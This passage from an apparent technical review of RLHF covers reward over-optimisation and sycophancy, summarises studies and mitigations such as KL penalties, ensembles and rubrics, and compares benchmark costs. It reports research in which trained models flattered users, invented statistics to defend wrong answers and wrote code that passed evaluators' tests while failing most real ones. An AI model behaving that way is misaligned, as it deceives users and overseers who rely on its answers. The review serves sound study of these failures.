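The trial was a poor check on this reward because OpenAI's metrics for such trials include thumbs ratings, so it partly measured what training had just optimised. A more accurate model of users' ratings wouldn't have helped, since users really did approve of the answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

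### Convincing wrong answers

If labellers can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, RLHF might teach a model to persuade them rather than to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues tested this with people on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models by SFT and then PPO. For the passage questions, they used either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or one trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

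The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 computing and electronics students. The readers had three minutes per passage question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each group assessed pre- and post-RLHF answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had written them.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
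|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions they could answer doesn't distort it. After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the SFT model's attempt, which evaluators had found easier to fault, passed 58.3%. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far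 less often.

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF pipeline. A reply by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes that. They found from the published code that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never received the passage. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and can only learn to argue more persuasively.

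They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and the full passage for both policy and reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result.

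According to the reply, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is partly fair, since nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes. But their evaluators could consult the passage, and the reward model couldn't. The passage results are better read as showing what happens when a reward contains almost no information about correctness than as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

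This objection applies less to the programming result, because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. However, a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, and the reward wasn't a learned preference model. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study for either task, so nobody knows how often the corrected models would mislead people.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to above 80%, but it also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common in a test about marketplace products. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested an extreme case, rewarding Qwen3 models only for shifting someone's belief. When the recipient was stubborn, invented claims rose from about one per exchange to more than six after 100 training steps. That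 reward is much cruder than a typical preference model, but current preference models also favour confidence. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their preference models scored plainly stated wrong answers above the same answers with an expression of doubt.

### Do SFT models show these problems too?

The SFT model is often about as sycophantic as the finished one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open model families through training and measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, or gave advice that protected the user's self-image. Each cell below gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after pretraining, SFT and preference training.

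| Test | SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion | Tülu 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when OLMo 3 went through a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

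This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF with a reward model, because the preference stage in all three families used DPO or a similar direct method and the models are small. Much of their SFT data also came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so SFT may have passed on sycophancy that those larger models learned from it.

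Persuasive errors also appeared before RLHF. Wen and colleagues' SFT models invented evidence, and evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of their wrong answers, but the invented evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical and so easier to catch than after RLHF. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, PPO itself made answers longer than the SFT model's.

Sycophancy can also increase after training ends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A developer who tests a model only on isolated questions could therefore underestimate how sycophantic it will be in a product that remembers its users.

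## How can over-optimisation be limited?

Developers can limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point, discount the reward scores they trust least, keep some supervised training in the mix, or improve the reward itself. All of these have delayed over-optimisation or made it milder, and a few combinations have removed it in particular experiments. None of them deals well with errors that the reward model makes consistently and with high confidence. People rated the results in early tests of the KL penalty, but nearly all newer tests have relied on other models or automatic text scores.

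### KL penalties and early stopping

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with different KL coefficients (β) and asked labellers to rate the answers. Ratings were best with β between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at 0 and at 2. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' simulation, in which a KL penalty improved quality no more than stopping early did.

The two results are compatible. Suppose that InstructGPT, like the simulated policies, followed the same curve of quality against KL whatever the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy would pass the point of highest quality before training ended. With β at 2, it would barely change, because even the policy that best meets the RLHF objective would raise the odds of one answer over another by a factor of only 1.6 for each point of difference in their scores. A coefficient of 0.01 or 0.02 would keep it near the point of highest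 quality. The human ratings therefore show that the amount of drift matters and that a penalty is one way to control it. Showing that a penalty does more than early stopping would require labellers to compare penalised and unpenalised policies at the same KL.

A coefficient β that works well in one project is a poor guide to the next, because β is measured in reward per nat. If a developer multiplies all the scores by ten, β has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which a policy trained against a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 before over-optimisation disappeared, and this noticeably reduced its final gold reward.

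That problem applies to the method in general. The penalty applies to all movement away from the reference policy, whether the policy is learning to write better answers or to exploit an error in the reward model. It also gives no protection against errors that the policy can reach with very little drift, as the theory of heavy-tailed rewards shows.

Early stopping avoids having to choose β, but it can do no better than the best point of an ordinary run. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a summarisation task reached its highest gold reward at around 100 nats. Their method, described below, finished above that peak, so even perfectly timed early stopping would have produced a worse model.

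### Stopping each reward at its useful maximum

Many developers add several rewards together, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. If the rewards stop being useful at different points, no single stopping time suits them all. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead sets a target for each reward and trains the policy to reach the targets without exceeding them.

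The experiment used GPT-2, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched a human reply, counting synonyms as matches. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the human reply, such as asking a question. The average of several other text metrics served as the gold standard, so no person judged the results.

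To find the targets, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded where the evaluation score began to fall. They then fitted a surface to all these results and took its highest point. This gave a different pair of targets from the two separate peaks, because the rewards were correlated. Their most successful method reaches the targets with as little drift as possible, by solving

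$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi}\;\Big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \xi_i\,\big(R_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)\Big]$$

where R_i is the policy's average score on reward i, θ_i is the target for that reward, and ξ_i is a weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training. While a reward is below its target, its weight rises and the policy works harder to increase it. Above the target the weight falls and can become negative, so that the policy gains by lowering the score again.

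This method beat PPO with fixed weights when the researchers allowed both the same ten preliminary runs for choosing settings. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. But the targets had to be fairly precise, since setting them 10% higher or lower made the final policy worse. Another version needs only one run, during which it looks for the targets by periodically checking the gold standard. It worked well here, though Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the range of possible targets was so small that the search could have begun near a good one by luck. Finding the targets would be much harder with more than two rewards, or with a large model judged by people.

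The idea also applies to a single learned reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this version as a baseline, again finding the target from runs without a KL penalty. A target found this way may stop the policy too soon, because penalised policies in Gao and colleagues' simulation reached the same proxy reward after less drift. If the gold reward depends only on drift, as it did there, the constrained policy will reach the target before its gold reward peaks.

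### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task from different random starting points. If one member scores an answer far above the others, the high score is probably a mistake. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k that k models give an answer:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

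The mean dilutes one model's error. The minimum excludes an overestimate if at least one member doesn't share it. The last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement between members, scaled by λ.

Their set-up followed Gao and colleagues', with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters each. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n at up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single reward models with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the minimum of the proxies' scores or penalising their variance produced no over-optimisation, but using the mean produced some when the labels were noisy.

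Over-optimisation was harder to limit with PPO. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance reduced it, but the researchers had to add a KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. This was a twentieth of the penalty required with a single reward model, and it didn't noticeably reduce performance. Four or five ensemble members were enough, and the exact weight on the variance penalty, λ, made little difference.

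Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using reward models trained on human comparisons. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each version, to compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 answers was best.

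Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models tested, the chosen summaries beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. With reinforcement learning, separately pretrained ensembles were also the least likely to over-optimise. An even larger T5 reward model scored the outputs in both cases. Ensembles also did better when the outputs were scored by a separate language model that had not seen the preference data, but these scores showed more cases in which quality fell as KL grew.

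The policies still learned habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

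An example shows why combining scores doesn't help here. Three reward models score three answers to the earlier career question, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Gold reward | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five useful ideas | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic, but one model overrates it | 0.0 | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
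| Long list of platitudes, which all three overrate | 0.2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean wrongly ranks the off-topic answer above the useful one. The minimum and the variance penalty correct this, but all three methods still rank the platitudes highest. The models' scores for the platitudes are almost identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

Adding more members to the ensemble wouldn't change this. If each model's error is a shared part plus an independent part with variance v, averaging k models reduces the variance of the independent part to v/k but leaves the shared part unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

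The labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, the gold model that judged the answers also labelled the training pairs, and the mistakes added to the labels were random, so they favoured no particular style. Human comparisons can slightly favour long or copied summaries, and every model in the ensemble then learns the same bias. This can't explain the lists, because the comparisons showed no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

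### Supervised data as a brake

Developers using DPO, which has no reward model to put into an ensemble, can instead train on the DPO loss plus the ordinary SFT loss on good answers. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization In RLHF* (Liu, Lu and Zhang, 2024) shows that this has the same effect as being pessimistic about the reward.

Pessimism here means preparing for the worst reward that is still consistent with the comparisons. An imaginary adversary picks a reward r that makes the policy look bad next to a baseline policy π_b, but pays a price if r fits the human comparisons poorly:

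$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}L_{\text{RM}}(r)\Big]$$

L_RM is the reward-model loss and η sets how pessimistic the policy is. An answer the comparisons don't cover is risky, because the adversary can give it a low reward without increasing L_RM.

The SFT loss appears when the order of the maximum and minimum is swapped. For a fixed r, the best policy is the one from DPO's derivation, and the policy's reward minus its KL penalty then equals β log Z(x). Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves

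$$\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y) = -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

for an answer y from the baseline. The reference policy is fixed, so the only part that training can change is −β log π(y | x), which is the SFT loss on the baseline's answers multiplied by β. The reward-model loss becomes the DPO loss, as before. The whole problem is therefore to minimise

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

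In practice, the preferred answers in the dataset can serve as the baseline's answers.

The earlier example with three possible answers shows the effect of adding an SFT loss. Labellers disagreed about A and B, and nobody judged C. The DPO loss is 0.69 whether the policy gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each or gives them 0.05 each and C the remaining 0.90. The SFT loss on A and B is 0.80 for the first policy and 3.00 for the second. With a weight of 0.1 on the SFT loss, the totals are 0.77 and 0.99, so shifting probability from A and B to C now increases the loss.

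The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward must be in the set the adversary can choose from. The comparisons must cover the kinds of answers a good policy would give, though they needn't cover every possible answer. Swapping the maximum and minimum requires a well-behaved set of rewards, such as a convex one, and training must find the minimum. A neural network trained on a modest dataset satisfies these conditions only roughly.

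Pessimism also doesn't correct a bias in the labels. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, a reward that favours flattery fits the comparisons best, and the preferred answers used for the SFT loss will be flattering too. The SFT term also pulls the policy towards the baseline's answers even where the policy could do better.

### Rubrics aimed at the best answers

Making a reward model more accurate on every answer takes a lot of work, and some errors matter more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate that errors matter most among the answers that the proxy ranks highest. They express the gold reward as a rank between 0 and 1, the fraction of the starting policy's answers that an answer beats. If the proxy gives an answer rank u, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies that answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). When β is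 0.1, the policy draws 63% of its answers from the tenth that the proxy ranks highest.

Misranking good answers therefore does far more harm than misranking bad ones. The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives the following results at β = 0.1, with a KL of 1.3 nats in all three cases.

| Proxy's ranking of answers | Average true rank of the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 |
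| Worst half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.60 |

The calculation assumes that the proxy gives equal scores to equally good answers, so it rules out a proxy that prefers longer or more flattering answers of the same quality. It also scrambles bad answers only within the bottom half. If the proxy ranks some terrible answers among the best, as in the example of errors that affect only poor answers, those errors matter a great deal. In practice, this means checking the answers that the reward model scores highest, whether or not they are good.

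Zhang and colleagues compute the reward from rubrics. GPT-4.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, with weights from 1 to 3, and a smaller model checks which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the weights are 3, 3 and 1, an answer that misses only one of the criteria with weight 3 scores 4/7, or 0.57.

A basic rubric often gives very good answers the same score. One method for separating them collects answers from stronger models, scores them with the current rubric and takes the top two. GPT-4.1 then identifies what distinguishes these two answers and adds it to the rubric, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two answers tied until the rubric required a statement that the patient needed urgent imaging.

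They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with these rubrics and compared it with Qwen's own finished model of the same size. On medical questions, the model trained with the basic rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons, and the model trained with rubrics refined on several varied pairs of excellent answers won 34.4%. SFT on the stronger model's answers reached 25.8%, better than the basic rubrics but worse than the refined ones. Refinement also raised the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of good answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors.

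With the basic rubrics, win rates peaked early in long runs and then dropped quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the drop until late in training but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, to separate over-optimisation from differences of taste, so the win rates don't show whether people would prefer the answers. Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, are a more independent check, and they rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

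### Labels where the policy and reward model disagree

New comparisons are most useful where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases by comparing an answer's reward with its log probability under the starting policy. It expresses both in standard deviations from their averages over eight answers to the same prompt. The conflict score is the absolute difference between the two. An answer with a reward two standard deviations above average and a log probability one below has a conflict score of 3.

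Annotators receive a prompt if its answers have high conflict scores and the policy and reward model also rank those answers differently. The reward model trains on the new labels, and the policy then trains against the improved reward model. The experiments used a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, each trained on only part of the relevant data. On helpfulness, the average gold reward was −2.32 after ordinary PPO, 1.03 when the researchers labelled randomly chosen answers and 3.36 when they labelled the same number of high-conflict answers. The three methods ranked in the same order on a safety test.

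Although the method is meant for human feedback, all the new labels came from reward models or GPT-4o. In the results above, the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final policy, which favours any method that uses its labels. The method's advantage over random labelling is more informative, because both methods used that model's labels.

Conflict between the starting policy and the reward model is also an imperfect guide to error. Long answers tend to have lower log probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the conflict score may flag answers for unusual length rather than error. More seriously, if the starting policy tends to flatter users and the reward model gives flattery high scores, there is no conflict and nobody checks the answer.

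### Reward models that change with the policy

Fresh human labels help keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, but they are slow to collect. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step without new human labels. Their reward model takes as input both the answer and the policy's hidden states, the internal numerical representations that the policy computes while processing the text. After each policy update, they train the last part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt, treating them as preferred and rejected. Because answers become more alike as training goes on, they also add a loss term that spreads the scores out.

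With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model, from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, it raised a smaller policy's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

Surprisingly, a reward model can improve by learning from its own scores, but this seems to require the policy's hidden states. When Huang and colleagues retrained only the scoring layer on its own scores, without those hidden states, the win rate on summaries fell to 66.9%. Even with the hidden states, the training pairs contain no new information about what people want. If the reward model ranks a bad answer as the best of the group with high confidence, the update increases that confidence. Huang and colleagues also found that their policies drifted further from the starting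 model than ordinary ones did. They interpret this as resistance to over-optimisation because the final win rates were better, but they didn't track a gold reward throughout training to see whether it had peaked.

### Discounting fragile updates

Ono and colleagues change how the policy learns from the reward model, but not the reward model itself. In the algorithm they use, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, so an error that flips the sign changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

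To find advantages that could easily have the wrong sign, the researchers calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse them. If A is the answer's advantage, h the vector that the final layer receives for it, and h̄ the group's average vector, this distance is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers are both at a distance of 5 from the average vector and ε is 0.05. An advantage of 0.5 gives Δ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, so training halves the advantage. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.02 and a weight of −1.5, so training reverses that update. The researchers choose ε separately for each batch so that a set share of answers has Δ below it and therefore has its updates reversed. In one set of tests the share was 40%.

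They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, an ensemble with a variance penalty, and behaviour-supported regularisation, which penalises answers unlike the reward model's training data. The table gives win rates against human-written reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the answers from the two smallest policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the rest.

| Task and policy | SFT | Ordinary RL | Ensemble | Behaviour-supported | Sign-based weights |
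|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

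On general instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning left both policies worse than SFT alone, and the ensemble roughly restored them to the SFT level. The ensemble did badly on summaries, but this isn't a fair test of ensembles in general, because its three members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total number of parameters similar. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a fixed budget might do better with one larger reward model.

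The sign-based weights helped most where the reward model was weak. On summaries, the gain was 39 percentage points for the smallest policy and about one point for the largest. The gain also shrank as the reward model received more training data. The method takes almost no extra time, but it still needs a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed with or without the weights when β was 0.001. The researchers also used the judge's win rates to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a reliable judge couldn't do.

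A large Δ means that a small change to the reward model wouldn't flip the sign of an answer's advantage, but that sign can still be wrong. If a reward model consistently gives padded answers much higher scores, their advantages will have the wrong sign and a large Δ. The method would leave those updates almost unchanged, as would an ensemble whose members all scored padding too highly.

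## What does RLHF gain and lose on tests compared with supervised fine-tuning alone?

People usually prefer an RLHF model's answers to an SFT model's, often by a wide margin. RLHF has mixed effects on other tests. In InstructGPT, SFT and RLHF each lowered some reading and translation scores, and how much each contributed varied by test. More recent open models improve on most tests after SFT but show some losses in factual recall and safety.

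### What labellers preferred

RLHF's clearest gain is in human preference. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2 points). This is a large gap, given that labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. InstructGPT therefore hadn't just learned the tastes of a few contractors or one style of request.

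InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples. A good prompt therefore provides some of the benefit of training. InstructGPT won slightly more often against the SFT model than against the prompted GPT-3, even though labellers generally ranked the SFT model higher of the two. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

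RLHF also improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3 gave an answer that was both true and informative 25.1% of the time, the SFT model 27.1% and the PPO model 75.2%. The SFT model's answers were true 51.5% of the time, so almost half of its true answers were uninformative. The PPO model's gain over SFT was smaller when the instructions told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. With that prompt, 87.9% of the PPO model's answers were true, but only 38.2% were both true and informative, compared with 25.7% of the SFT model's.

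The results on toxic language were less favourable. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful text, SFT lowered GPT-3's average toxicity score from 0.233 to 0.199, and PPO scored about the same, at 0.205. But PPO had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, so when the prompt asked for text that was as biased and offensive as possible, it scored 0.427, far above SFT's 0.256 and GPT-3's 0.285.

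Training the SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training the final InstructGPT model took 60, about 12 times as much but under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Part of the 60 was spent on ordinary pretraining text, which the team mixed into PPO to limit the alignment tax. This roughly doubled the training time. RLHF also required rankings for 33,000 prompts. Using the extra computation for more SFT on the same demonstrations would probably have achieved little, because the model had already made 16 passes through them. A fair comparison of value for money would give SFT as many new demonstrations as the money spent on rankings could buy.

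### How much of the InstructGPT tax came from SFT

Ouyang and colleagues also published benchmark scores for the SFT models, so the losses since GPT-3 can be divided roughly between the two stages. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, using PPO without the added pretraining text. Zero-shot prompts contained no solved examples, and few-shot prompts contained some. The changes in the last two columns were calculated before rounding.

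| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | GPT-3 to SFT | SFT to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions on a passage, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | −6.6 | −14.0 |
| DROP, passage questions that need counting or arithmetic, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | −11.7 | −2.7 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | +0.6 | −8.1 |
| QuAC, a conversation about a passage, few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | +3.4 | −12.8 |
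| French to English translation, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | −4.9 | −8.5 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | −5.0 | +1.8 |
| RTE, whether a passage supports a conclusion, zero-shot | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | +0.7 | +13.4 |

SFT accounts for about a third of the total loss on SQuADv2 and on translation, and about four-fifths on zero-shot DROP. On HellaSwag, SFT lowered the score and PPO then recovered some of the loss. On QuAC and few-shot DROP, SFT slightly improved the score, which fell afterwards. Scores on RTE rose a good deal, although the test has only 277 questions and so is fairly noisy.

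This division is only approximate because PPO didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, whereas PPO's starting model was trained for two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. This lighter training may have preserved more of GPT-3's abilities. If the starting model had scored 62 on SQuADv2, for example, then SFT would have lowered InstructGPT's score by about 2 points and reinforcement learning by about 18, instead of 7 and 14. The table is a fair comparison of the two finished models, but it may understate how much reinforcement learning lowered the scores.

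Some of these losses may also be due more to the style of the answers than to a lack of ability. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC use the F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a short reference. In an example from DROP, the question is which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A correct 12-word sentence containing those three words would score only 0.4 if every word is counted. A model that has learned to answer customers in full sentences will lose points this way.

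The DROP results fit this explanation for SFT. The SFT model scored 11.7 points below GPT-3 without examples in the prompt, but the gap disappeared when examples showed the expected format. PPO's loss is harder to explain this way, because the PPO model stayed about 8 points behind the SFT model even with examples. The PPO model may have a stronger habit of writing at length that the examples didn't overcome, but that would still be a loss for users who want short answers.

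SFT can raise some test scores and lower others without any reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of SFT data for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding examples of precise instruction-following to a basic mixture raised the score on IFEval, a test of that skill, from 61.7 to 74.1, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a Python programming test, from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding safety examples lowered the programming score to 14.0.

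### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax can become a gain in larger models. They measured average accuracy before and after RLHF on seven tests, covering general knowledge, science questions, trivia and story completion. Their smaller models got worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about level when it did. TriviaQA was the only one of the seven tests on which the larger models didn't improve.

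They saw the same pattern in programming. They applied RLHF to models that had been trained further on Python code, using conversations that contained almost no code. This made the small models worse at HumanEval and the large ones better. The 52-billion-parameter model improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or 100. But the gains were modest, and a suitable prompt improved the original code model slightly more. RLHF may therefore have made existing skills easier to use without adding new ones.

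This experiment can't show what RLHF loses on tests compared with SFT, because its baseline was the raw pretrained model. Bai and colleagues had only trained the model to behave as if it had been given a long prompt describing a good assistant, with no separate stage of SFT on human demonstrations. They also pointed out that 52-billion-parameter models had produced the answers in their comparisons, so the data suited large policies better than small ones. Listing the options in multiple-choice questions also helped large models and hurt small ones, which made some improvements with size look more sudden.

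OpenAI reported a similar result for a much stronger model in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The baseline was again the pretrained model, so a loss from SFT and a gain from RLHF could have cancelled out.

The InstructGPT scores don't fit the idea that larger models lose less on tests from RLHF. The next table shows how the few-shot scores of the PPO models differed from those of SFT models of the same size.

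| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | +1.5 | −1.6 | −14.0 |
| DROP | −2.2 | −3.9 | −8.1 |
| QuAC | −4.1 | −2.5 | −12.8 |
| French to English | −3.1 | −1.8 | −8.5 |
| HellaSwag | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

On the four tests that require a written answer, the largest model lost the most. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reviews earlier work and concludes that the alignment tax shrinks as models get larger within the families studied, but this comparison suggests the opposite. Size may not be the cause, because all three policies were trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was far smaller than the largest policy, and the learning rates differed. The larger models also had more ability to lose.

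The type of test may explain much of the disagreement. Five of the seven tests that Bai and colleagues used were multiple-choice, as were the GPT-4 exam questions and HellaSwag, on which InstructGPT's PPO models did relatively well. A model can still pick the right option after its way of writing answers has changed. InstructGPT's largest losses were on tests that required the model to write a translation or a short answer in the expected form. A finding of no tax on exams is therefore weak evidence about tasks that depend on exact wording.

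### Scores after each stage of training

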